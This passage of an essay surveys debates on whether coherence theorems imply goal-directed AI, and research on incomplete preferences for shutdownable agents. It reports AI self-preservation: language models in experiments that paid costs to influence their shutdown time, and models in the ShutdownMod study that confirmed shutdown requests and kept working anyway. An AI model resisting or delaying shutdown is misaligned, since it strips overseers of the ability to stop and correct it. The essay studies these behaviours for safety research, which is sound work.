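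| Advanced AI will correct its own irrationalities | Soares, who ranked it below his main reasons | Strong; this is a form of the coherence argument |

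## From 2018: The objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Several of MIRI's reasons for studying ideal agents would be stronger if every capable AI had to become one. In December 2018 Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that the coherence theorems do not show this. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he accepted the case for modelling a superintelligent machine as an expected-utility maximizer. But he thought this model could not be used to predict what the machine would do, because every possible way of behaving maximizes some utility function.

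Shah thought that the familiar dangers, such as an AI resisting being switched off, come mostly from goal-directed AIs. He defined goal-directedness only informally, as roughly a tendency to bring about particular outcomes in varied circumstances. He asked whether one could infer that an AI is goal-directed just from knowing that it is intelligent.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose you know an agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history h of the world. Define

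U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway. Any other behaviour scores less, so the agent's policy is the best possible by this measure. Shah noted that the construction had appeared in an earlier paper.

One of his examples is an agent with a randomly generated policy. A robot that can only twitch left or right could be such an agent. Before switching it on, its maker flips a coin for every possible history and gives the robot the list of results to follow. If the flips for the first three histories it encounters all came up left, the robot twitches left three times and scores 3.

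Suppose a trader connects the robot to a taxi company, so that a left twitch buys a $50 ride to the next city around San Francisco Bay and a right twitch declines. The robot travels from Berkeley back to Berkeley and loses $150, like the taxi rider with circular preferences. But unlike the rider, who wanted to keep the money, the robot has a utility function that doesn't depend on money. Declining the second ride would have saved $50 but lowered the robot's score from 3 to 2. The trader made a profit, but no other choice would have given the robot a higher score, so it did not follow a dominated strategy. Shah added that it is hard to see such a robot as having preferences at all, in which case there is nothing to exploit.

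His colleague Daniel Filan thought that coherence should at least rule out giving someone unlimited money for nothing. Shah replied that no theorem rules out even that, because the giver might value the other person's happiness or trust them to spend the money better.

The construction needs a small repair, because an agent might gain by breaking its policy once. A commenter who had helped write an earlier paper containing the construction pointed this out. Suppose the robot's third twitch knocks it off a table and destroys it, so that following the list scores 3. A second robot that twitched the other way at the third step, then followed the list for seven more steps, would score 2 + 0 + 7 = 9. The remedy is to score every step 0 from the first departure onwards, which gives the second robot 2. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming a world without such endings.

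Some readers suspected that the robot would be dangerous after all, because it can't twitch once somebody breaks it. A robot that tried to maximize its twitching might seize resources to protect itself, but this robot isn't trying to do anything. If it falls off the table, an observer can describe it as having wanted to fall at that moment.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is still informative. Shah later described it as a way of writing down choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and describing an arbitrary chooser takes a separate entry for each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. With lotteries over the outcomes, there are infinitely many possible choices, but ten numbers still determine every choice if the chooser obeys the axioms. The theorem doesn't specify those numbers, and Shah thought the danger from AI depended on what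 they were.

He also offered a thought experiment. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should be just as dangerous in a world without chance, where it can predict everything perfectly. Lotteries never come up in that world, so the theorem implies only that the AI ranks outcomes transitively. He thought it would be strange if transitivity alone led to catastrophe.

Shah thought that a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, since it might predict in detail how the world would respond to each action and then ignore those predictions when choosing. He fully agreed that nobody would build such a robot. But that conclusion depends on facts about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theorem.

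He made a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The worst result of this slight error is a stubbed toe. The fear makes more sense for a machine with a simple goal that leaves out something important. Shah expected a machine with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple.

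So coherence alone doesn't show that an AI will have goals, and it can't rule out a capable AI without them. Shah suggested that people could try to build one.

### What the theorem would let researchers discard

The dispute turned to research priorities in February 2019, in the comments under a post by Ngo. Wei Dai asked what larger argument Yudkowsky had meant coherence to support. Shah answered that coherence seemed mainly to imply that people can affect a superintelligent AI only through its utility function, because mathematics fixes everything else. If so, researchers could "throw out any approach that isn't going to affect" that function. Shah thought this was Yudkowsky's main reason for making the argument. Researchers could still pursue corrigibility by looking for a utility function that produces it, as MIRI had done with the shutdown button.

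Dai replied that Yudkowsky had explicitly disclaimed the premise, allowing in the Arbital articles that an AI could be powerful without being highly optimized, and so without appearing coherent. Dai thought Shah had missed this distinction.

Shah became less confident that he had described Yudkowsky's view correctly, and admitted that he didn't know what the distinction was supposed to capture. He would still have bet at even odds that he had the gist right, because the disclaimer was a tiny part of Yudkowsky's writing and treated the exception as unlikely. In any case, he said, the belief seemed common among people working on AI safety in Yudkowsky's circles, and somebody should debunk it. Ngo agreed. Dai objected that outsiders judge researchers in this field largely by reputation, so critics should be careful about whose errors they announce. Shah answered that his post had linked to Yudkowsky's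 work as the best explanation of the view, without saying that Yudkowsky held it. The first disputed question listed in Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion* is what point Yudkowsky was trying to make.

Yudkowsky did reason this way at least once, about Asimov's laws, but nobody was planning to build robots that followed those laws. His objections to tool AI and capability amplification didn't rest on coherence, so in published writing the theorems seem to have ruled out very little.

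They may have eliminated more in conversation. In the discussion under Grace's 2021 essay, Shah recalled that he used to hear arguments like this fairly often:

1. There will be superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, so it will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. People can therefore model it as an expected-utility maximizer.
4. It will therefore pursue subgoals such as survival and resources, and kill everyone.

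This is one person's memory, but at least one reader of the original post called it very surprising and said it had changed how they thought about modelling intelligence. So some people probably did hold the view Shah was arguing against.

His construction also shows that the rule for discarding research wouldn't have worked. If a utility function can depend on the whole history, then any change to an AI's behaviour changes the function that describes it. Retraining the AI, forbidding it to lie, and making it wait for approval would all change its utility function, so the rule wouldn't discard research on any of them. The rule would discard something only if advanced AI had to have a narrower kind of utility function, such as one that depends only on final results. Several defences of the coherence argument try to justify such a restriction.

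### Outcomes that some optimizer cares about

Dai proposed a restriction on utility functions in the same discussion. Whatever is optimizing an AI can't react to differences that don't matter to it. Dai therefore treated two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. A utility function has to give both histories the same number.

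Suppose a robot twitches according to a random sequence R. Nobody is likely to care whether it followed R or another random sequence, R′, so histories containing R and R′ belong to the same group. No utility function over these groups can favour R alone, so Shah's construction fails. Dai thought this gave the argument real content, though he wasn't sure what larger point it served.

The robot can still qualify as coherent if it is indifferent between all the groups, because R is then as good as anything else and complete indifference satisfies all four axioms. Excluding this case requires the further assumption that advanced AI won't be indifferent to nearly everything, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

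Dai also has to specify whether the AI counts as one of the optimization processes. If it does, and it cares about R, then histories containing R get their own group. If it doesn't, the repair assumes that the AI will care only about things that matter to its makers, its training process or its competitors. Ngo replied to Dai that coherence does little to help an argument based on facts about which goals to expect.

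The repair may not restrict research much either. People who train an AI can care about how it gets its results, for example whether it lied. Succeeding honestly and succeeding by lying would then be different outcomes, and an AI could coherently refuse to lie.

### World states or whole histories

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, among lotteries with known odds, and most of the choices are hypothetical. Yudkowsky's argument concerns observed behaviour over time, from an agent that is often uncertain. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo tried to connect the two. He pictured the world as a series of states, called a trajectory. Each state is a snapshot of everything at one moment, and the agent's actions help determine the next state.

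If the agent's preferences are about states of the world at single moments, the taxi rider is incoherent, as Yudkowsky intended, but so are people with ordinary goals. A writer may hope that at least one person will read their book every year for a thousand years. No single state shows whether this has happened, because records disappear and people can forge them. Shah's example was a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. Someone who won't break a promise, whatever the results, also cares about more than states. Drexler's services, with their limits on time and resources, don't fit a description in terms of preferences about states either.

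An agent with preferences about trajectories can have any of these goals, but the rider could also enjoy going in circles. Whatever an agent does, some preference about trajectories makes it the best thing to do, so no behaviour would count as incoherent.

Ngo concluded that the claim had content only if preferences were over states, but he found further problems with that version. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without going against its preferences. If the agent is uncertain about the world, observers have to guess its beliefs as well as its preferences, and for any limited record of behaviour, some bizarre set of starting beliefs would make it sensible.

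Nobody returns to exactly the same state either. When the rider gets back to Berkeley, they are older and remember the trip. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, people will call you inconsistent, but they are ignoring the difference between having an ice cream and having one plus a memory of refusing it. No axiom requires a machine to ignore that difference.

Language models are an extreme case if the state is the text so far and each action adds a word. The text only gets longer, so the model can never return to an earlier state, and nothing it writes could show that it has circular preferences.

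Some of these problems are less serious than others. A commenter pointed out that exact ties almost never occur when rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range, which is a reason to set indifference aside. Engineers can also restart a program from a saved copy, with no memory of the last test, and offer it a different choice. Shah accepted that the claim isn't empty if people know what a system would do in situations it never meets. Strictly, they would also need to group histories into broader outcomes, since U(h, a) already covers every situation. But Shah was criticizing an argument that assumes only that an AI is intelligent, and nobody can run such tests on an AI that doesn't exist yet.

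In the same exchange, a critic of Shah's post complained that readers had concluded from it that the theorems were useless. The critic argued that even a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so we may learn something interesting about how it should swim from a theorem about wasted resources. Shah agreed, saying that the extra assumptions are often easy to find for a particular system.

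Whether maximizers tend to seek power also depends on whether their preferences are over states or trajectories. Alex Turner proved, roughly, that most agents with randomly chosen reward functions that care about the distant future steer towards situations that keep more final states within reach. Suppose that going left leads to one final state and going right leads to nine. If each of the ten states has a random value, the best one is on the right nine times out of ten. But if the values belong to whole trajectories, and there are nine routes to the state on the left and only one to each state on the right, then each side has nine trajectories and the best is on the right only half the time. A preference for twitching is rare in Turner's setting, but it needn't be rare among preferences over whole trajectories.

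Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal case for such subgoals has a similar gap. They assumed that extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly higher utility, but the twitching robot already has as much utility as it can get.

Ngo recommended talking about goal-directedness, a more openly subjective concept, instead of using formal coherence to predict behaviour. He later added a note to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* saying that he no longer trusted his two definitions but still stood by the general argument.

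### A theory for agents that already have goals

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. In a review for LessWrong's selection of the best posts of 2018, Kosoy read the coherence argument as the conditional claim that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected-utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it. Shah accepted the theorems on this reading, and wrote that they "simply describe how a goal-directed agent should think".

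This is the easiest version to defend because it drops the inference from intelligence to goals, but it also establishes less. Kosoy conceded that knowing an agent maximizes some utility function "doesn't buy us much" without limits on the function, and that Kosoy's preferred model of learning agents didn't look much like expected-utility maximization.

Kosoy still disagreed with Shah about what to work on. Kosoy argued that people would want powerful AI to protect them against other, unsafe AI, and that this would take sophisticated long-term planning, which is goal-directed almost by definition. Kosoy compared studying weakly goal-directed systems before strongly goal-directed ones to studying molecules without understanding atoms. Shah brought up Google Maps, Karnofsky's old example, as a planner that doesn't seek resources. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within a model that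 people gave it, whereas a general AI has to build its own model of the world, and any sophisticated model will include the fact that resources are useful. If people then carry out a plan they don't understand, Kosoy said, they become an extension of the machine. None of these arguments for studying agents depends on coherence theorems.

Shah had moved somewhat closer to Kosoy's view by then. When he wrote the post, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a large neural network, would lead to general AI. He had since come to think this more likely, and so thought goal-directed AI more likely too, though he wasn't sure that this kind of training produces goals.

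Ronny Fernandez tried to restore the link between maximizing and having goals in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, posted in December 2019. On this account, a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as a maximizer. A robot that constantly twitches does not seem goal-directed, because a program can predict it by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and worked out which twitch the robot's utility function favoured would be longer and no more accurate. A chess program does seem goal-directed, because asking which move would help it win is much easier than working through its code by hand.

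Shah thought this proved too much. For many people without technical training, a laptop is best modelled as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter raised a practical objection that to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, you have to work out how it would behave, and by then you can probably say directly whether it would deceive you.

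### A pressure towards coherence

Grace accepted in 2021 that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but thought it could still make some behaviour more likely. She also thought that coherence depends on whether an agent's behaviour is consistent with its own internal preferences, so an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

In one of her examples, a bot arranges a gym membership for its user. It offers to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and has lost the morning classes it paid extra for. An observer could say that the bot likes this exact series of deals. But if it really wants its user to have a good membership and keep their money, and it weighs these goals differently in each comparison, then it is wasting something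 it wants. The bot or its makers therefore have a reason to change it.

Grace described two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to show that inner conflict can be real even when it doesn't affect behaviour. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off eventually.

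Grace guessed that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed. Suppose a creature doesn't mind whether it trades a red ball for ten blue ones or for fifteen. It could sell a red ball for ten blue balls and buy it back for fifteen, losing five. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a price of around twelve blue balls. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin or to trade red and blue balls in some special order. So it will want roughly the same things as before and waste less in getting them.

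This is a reasonable guess about the direction of the pressure, but the pressure could be very weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace wrote shortly afterwards, argues that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for the problem to be a priority, and can alter its own preferences. It must also see the loss as a reason to change rather than as the acceptable result of a series of good trades. Grace noted that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices. A commenter added that an agent can learn to avoid one particular swindle, which is easier than reforming all its preferences and relieves much of the pressure to do so.

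In the discussion that followed, Grace distinguished between weakly having goals, which is being drawn towards something at least sometimes, and strongly having them, which is pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push an agent from weak goals to strong ones, though with unknown force. He objected to the earlier step from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program built from specialist knowledge, wouldn't care about anything, and questionable whether GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, cared about anything. Rob Bensinger suggested that Shah replace "imply" in his title with "entail", because in everyday speech "imply" can mean "make likely", and the post's title now uses "entail".

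Ngo was more sceptical of the claim that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected-utility maximizer. He wouldn't call it false, but he didn't know what it meant and doubted that anyone did. Grace needed inner preferences to escape Shah's construction. In a footnote, she suggested that an inner preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behaviour. The example of the parked cars partly answers him, because the people in the cars exist whether or not the cars move. Applying the same idea to a neural network would require finding the parts of it that correspond to the quarrelling couple.

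### Training that grades outcomes

The debate resumed in 2026 in the comments under Shah's post, where one commenter wrote that Shah's objection had lost track of the original argument. The commenter argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will penalize a strategy that runs in circles, and that evolution does the same to animals. An AI could in theory prefer circular trades above everything else, but training would eliminate that preference. The commenter cited a security incident as evidence that trained AI systems are coherent enough in practice to carry out a difficult attack.

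Suppose, for example, that training gives an agent 10 points for reaching San Francisco and subtracts 1 for each taxi ride. An agent that goes straight there from Berkeley earns 9. One that first travels in a full circle takes four rides and earns 6, so training favours the direct route.

A second commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the AI cares about outcomes, which needs a reason. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek things like resources and survival. Shah had shown only that the second part depends on the first. The second commenter agreed that training on outcomes is a good reason to expect an AI to care about them, and that developers already train AI that way. But that reason comes from how AI is trained, and no coherence theorem shows that an AI will care about outcomes. The second commenter also thought that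 the first commenter's earlier writings had tended to take this part for granted.

Elsewhere in the comments, someone called the title of Shah's post false and misleading, and argued that developers already train AI to do roughly what a reward maximizer does, which is enough to make it goal-directed. A defender of the title replied that if "coherent" is defined as "effective at bringing about future outcomes", then coherent agents are goal-directed more or less by definition. But the usual arguments define coherence in terms of the agent's own preferences, whatever those are about.

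The first commenter was right about Yudkowsky's 2015 argument, which always relied on some form of optimization to remove losses. But how much training removes depends on what is graded. Training on points alone discourages an AI from going in circles, which loses points, though it gives the AI no incentive to drop a preference for the scenic route when both routes score the same. If graders also mark an AI down for lying on the way to a good result, they are rewarding a preference about histories, that is, about how the result is reached.

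The second commenter expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes anyway, but thought the lack of an airtight theorem left an important opening for alignment research. To use that opening, researchers would have to find out which kinds of training produce a capable AI that still cares about how it gets its results.

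## From 2023: AI with incomplete preferences

Shah accepted the axioms and argued that they imply very little about behaviour. Other critics rejected completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. In 2023 Thornley argued that an agent can violate completeness and still avoid every sure loss. If so, training could remove every wasteful habit from a capable AI without turning it into an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley has since tried to train AI of this kind, because an agent with suitable gaps in its preferences may have no reason to stop people from switching it off.

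### A+, A and B

Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives an example in which A is mint ice cream, A+ is mint with chocolate chips, and B is pistachio. A customer may like the chips and still have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. This isn't indifference, because if pistachio had the same utility as both kinds of mint, the chips would add no utility. So no utility function fits these preferences, although they seem ordinary.

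A trader can try to exploit a customer with incomplete preferences. The trader offers pistachio for the customer's mint with chips, then plain mint for the pistachio, and the customer is willing to make both swaps. After the two trades, the customer has lost the chips and gained nothing.

Thornley's defence in *There are no coherence theorems* is a rule against taking any option worse than one you have already turned down. The customer turned down mint with chips in the first trade, and plain mint is worse than that, so the customer keeps the pistachio. This is no loss, because the customer doesn't prefer mint with chips to pistachio. The rule doesn't go against the customer's preferences here, because the customer had none between pistachio and plain mint.

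A customer who sees both trades coming can avoid the loss by planning. The customer can end up with mint with chips, pistachio or plain mint, and only plain mint is worse than one of the others. The customer can aim for either of the other two and stick to the plan. Foresight didn't save the taxi rider from Gustafsson's rebuilt pump, because the rider's preferences forced the losing choice. The ice cream customer, by contrast, could refuse either trade without going against a preference.

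Gustafsson doubts whether sticking to a plan is rational, but Thornley only needs engineers to be able to train an agent to do it.

### Where the critics attack the argument

The coherence argument works only if advanced AI will avoid sure losses and avoiding them requires a utility function. Bales disputed the first claim, using examples such as the company board with circular majority votes, and Thornley disputed the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed complete preferences, as did Savage, so their theorems can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. Only a money pump could show that, and the one against incomplete preferences fails if the agent follows Thornley's rule.

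One commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong", since the theorems Thornley discusses are real, and wanted a more compelling argument against completeness. The complaint about the title is mostly about wording, because Thornley meant that no theorem shows that every agent who fails to maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A more useful challenge from the discussion was to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously foolish.

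*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalised the defence as theorems. Roughly, Petersen's agent considers all its available plans at the start, discards any that is worse than another, picks one of the rest and follows it through. Petersen proved that such an agent never pursues a dominated strategy, however long or complicated the series of choices. The agent may still do badly if its beliefs about the world are wrong, but it couldn't have done better given what it knew and valued.

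### What the replies assume

Some defenders replied with theorems that do produce a utility function. John Wentworth offered a small theorem of this kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). It concerns an agent that cares about the state at some final time, in a world without chance, where each action leads to exactly one next state. An observer can watch which final state the agent steers towards when it could have reached others. If these choices never form a cycle, the observer can rank the final states and assign each a utility.

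This restriction to final states excludes Shah's twitching robot, which is coherent only because its utility function covers whole histories. But an observer who builds the ranking this way also has to treat every choice as a preference. Suppose that a customer who prefers mint with chips to plain mint picks pistachio over mint with chips on Monday, and plain mint over pistachio on Tuesday. The observer would infer circular preferences, even though the customer didn't end up with something worse than another flavour on offer on either day. Wald's theorem, which defenders also cite, assumes completeness.

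In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) gave a different reply. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that nothing is wrong with an agent that refuses to trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Nate Soares then persuaded Wentworth that this was a mistake. In the revised view, such an agent passes up gains and would do better by its own standards if it committed itself to more complete preferences.

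To see how, picture the agent as a committee of two members that accepts a trade only if both agree. A coin flip will decide which trade is on offer. After heads, the trade is worth +3 to the first member and −1 to the second. After tails, it is worth −1 to the first and +3 to the second. One member always objects, so the committee refuses whichever trade comes up and gains nothing. If the members agree before the flip to accept either trade, each expects to gain

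0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

Both members prefer the agreement. A committee that keeps it acts as if it were maximizing the sum of their utilities, which is an ordinary utility function.

The argument works only if the agent resembles a committee whose members have vetoes, expects trades that help different members at different times, and can bind itself in advance. But an agent may lack a preference because it has little information or hasn't had time to think, rather than because its members are in conflict.

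Even a committee can collect the gain without changing its preferences. An agent that follows Petersen's rule compares whole plans before the flip and sees that accepting either trade beats refusing both. However, a commenter under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that this "just frontloads" the drift towards complete preferences, so that it all happens at the first step. That seems partly right, because an agent may look a lot like a maximizer once it has settled on a plan. Safety depends on whether the particular gap in the agent's preferences that people want to keep is still there after the planning.

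### No preference about when to stop

Thornley wants to keep a gap in an agent's preferences about shutdown. The 2015 work on the shutdown button assumed agents with complete preferences, as did a later theorem of Thornley's. Under the theorems' conditions, such an agent will be neutral about shutdown only if it values a short run and a long run exactly equally. Any difference gives it a reason to resist or seek shutdown, as with the cauldron robot.

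With incomplete preferences, the balance need not be exact, just as adding chips to the mint doesn't make the customer choose it over pistachio. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent can prefer one ten-hour trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any ten-hour trajectory and any twenty-hour one, however good or bad either is.

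Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley then proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to what *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. Roughly, it picks the action a that maximizes

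Σ w(ℓ) E[u | a, ℓ]

where the sum runs over the possible lengths ℓ, E[u | a, ℓ] is the utility it expects from the action if the run has that length, and the weights w(ℓ) stay fixed whatever it does.

Suppose an AI is writing a summary of a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown and a 35% chance of a late one. Its work will score 3 if the shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The AI could spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then score only 1 if the shutdown is early and 7 if it is late.

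| | Leave shutdown alone | Write the script |
|---|---|---|
| Score if shutdown is early | 3 | 1 |
| Score if shutdown is late | 9 | 7 |
| Chance of late shutdown | 35% | 75% |
| Expected score | 5.10 | 5.50 |
| Expected score with the weights fixed at 65% and 35% | 5.10 | 3.10 |

An agent that maximizes the expected score writes the script, but a neutral agent doesn't, because the script makes its work worse whenever it is shut down. An observer using Yudkowsky's standard could say that the neutral agent has missed a gain of 0.4, but the agent has no preference that this gain would satisfy.

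The proposal departs from expected-utility maximization less than its name suggests. Thornley notes that these agents' preferences are complete in deployment. Every action then leaves some chance of every length, so fixed weights on the lengths rank all the actions. The agent resembles a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. This also suggests an answer to the worry about committees. If each member cared only about the quality of the work at one length, the members could bargain over how much each length should count, but none would gain from changing how likely its own length was.

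Thornley sees POST as a third line of defence, after training AI to do what people want and training it to dislike resisting shutdown. Both targets depend on complicated human judgments. For example, delaying shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but delaying it by pleasing the user doesn't. POST doesn't refer to human wishes, and in theory it works even for an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips.

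Thornley uses coherence theorems to identify which simple condition to change, and machine learning then has to produce an agent that meets the new condition. MIRI's critics had attacked a different use of the theorems, which was to predict what every capable AI will become. A researcher who believed that capable AI must have complete preferences would have had little reason to try Thornley's approach.

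### Rewarding an agent for varying its choice

An ordinary learner that gets more reward from longer runs will always choose the long one. The Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) removes that incentive. The agent goes through the same situation many times, and on run number i it receives

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here c is its score, m is the best score available for the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, and n is how often it has already chosen that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the reward for a perfect short run equal to that for a perfect long run, and the factor in front lowers the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly.

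Suppose there are two lengths, two runs, and λ = 0.9, and the agent gets the best score every time. If it always chooses the longer length, it earns 1 on the first run and 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, on the second, for a total of 1.95. If it flips a coin each time, its second choice is equally likely to repeat the first, earning 0.95, or to differ, earning about 1.05, so its total averages 2.00. Strict alternation would earn more, so the trainers keep the agent from knowing its earlier choices, which makes choosing at random its best option.

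Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024, final version published December 2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this on simple agents that collect coins in small grids. In a typical grid, the run ends after two steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a two-step run, or one worth 4 in a three-step run. An ordinary learner always presses the button, while the ideal DReST agent presses it half the time and takes the best coin it can reach either way. The agents learned to behave roughly like this ideal. But they learned a separate policy for each grid, so the experiment couldn't show whether this behavior would carry over to new situations.

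Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. They measured neutrality by the randomness of the agent's choice between lengths:

neutrality = −Σ P(ℓ) log₂ P(ℓ)

With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice and 1 if it chooses each length half the time. The researchers measured usefulness as the fraction of the best possible score that the agent earned for its chosen length. On the new grids, ordinary agents scored 0 for neutrality under both training algorithms, while DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77. The DReST agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 under both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. Their greater usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing at random stopped the networks from memorizing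 their training grids.

### Language models and the price of a later shutdown

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models. The models read about a task and chose when to be shut down and how well to do the work. In one prompt, an analysis could score 5 or 3 if the model was shut down after 50,000 time steps, and 9 or 7 if it was shut down after 100,000. The reward favoured choosing at random between the options that scored 5 and 9.

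The more important test used problems like the legal summary, which weren't in the models' training. Writing the script always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each shutdown time. In the June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the results looked excellent. DReST training cut the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% in one small model and from 42% to 23% in another. The share of prompts on which the models were more likely than not to influence shutdown, despite the lower scores, fell from more than half to 1% or less.

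The researchers later found that the order of the options had produced part of this effect. In October 2026 they published new experiments with four other models, mostly larger, in which they shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. They compared DReST with otherwise identical training on an ordinary reward. The table shows the share of answers in which the models paid to influence shutdown, as reported in the new version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. It covers the main test and a later test where doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

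| Model | Main test: ordinary reward | Main test: DReST | Small gains: ordinary reward | Small gains: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model in the right direction, but a neutral agent would score 0% in every column. On the main test, all four models still gave something up to influence shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. They did much better at the behaviour that training rewarded. On new tasks like those in training, their neutrality scores were between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training, and they almost always chose the better work for the length they picked. So learning to choose lengths at random did not reliably make the models refuse to give something up for a later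 shutdown. Thornley's theorem connects the two behaviours, but only for agents that meet its other conditions, and these models evidently don't meet all of them reliably.

The researchers checked whether DReST had simply made the models more random. When influencing shutdown improved the work at one or both lengths, the DReST models still chose it in 95% to 100% of answers. When it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length, they chose it in only 3% to 8%. On the test with small gains, two models also fell from well above 50% to below it, which randomness alone couldn't have caused. These checks are fairly convincing, but the models were answering written questions about shutdown, and the researchers have yet to test DReST on agents that carry out long tasks.

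Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, did study such tasks in *ShutdownMod*, though not with DReST. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven current models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, at 11.7%. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, explaining that they had work to finish.

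On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of this non-compliance consisted of continuing to work. Neutrality wouldn't necessarily prevent that, because it only rules out sacrificing something to influence shutdown, and an agent may be able to ignore a message without sacrificing anything. The proposal is better suited to a switch that works without the agent's cooperation, where resisting would take some effort.

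### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says he thinks the technique sacrifices too much performance. Longer runs are often better, he points out, because the agent can do more good in them. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an ideal DReST agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary learner collects 4. If the larger coin were worth 400, the DReST agent would still collect the coin worth 2 half the time. It would also still get a perfect score for usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

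Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail or stay free, and that in both cases they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Neutral agents ignore their influence over shutdown in the same way, but by design, because an agent that considered this influence would have a reason to use it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure isn't usefulness in the everyday sense. They hope the loss of usefulness will be small in practice, where agents can rarely choose their shutdown time outright, but they haven't yet measured it.

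Thorstad also doubts that the problem is hard enough to justify this drawback. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An AI that cares about people's wishes could similarly want to keep working and still stop on request, and it could take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorem to argue that AI in general will resist shutdown, but a weaker one to Thornley's proposal, which is meant for the case where training has failed and the AI doesn't care what people want.

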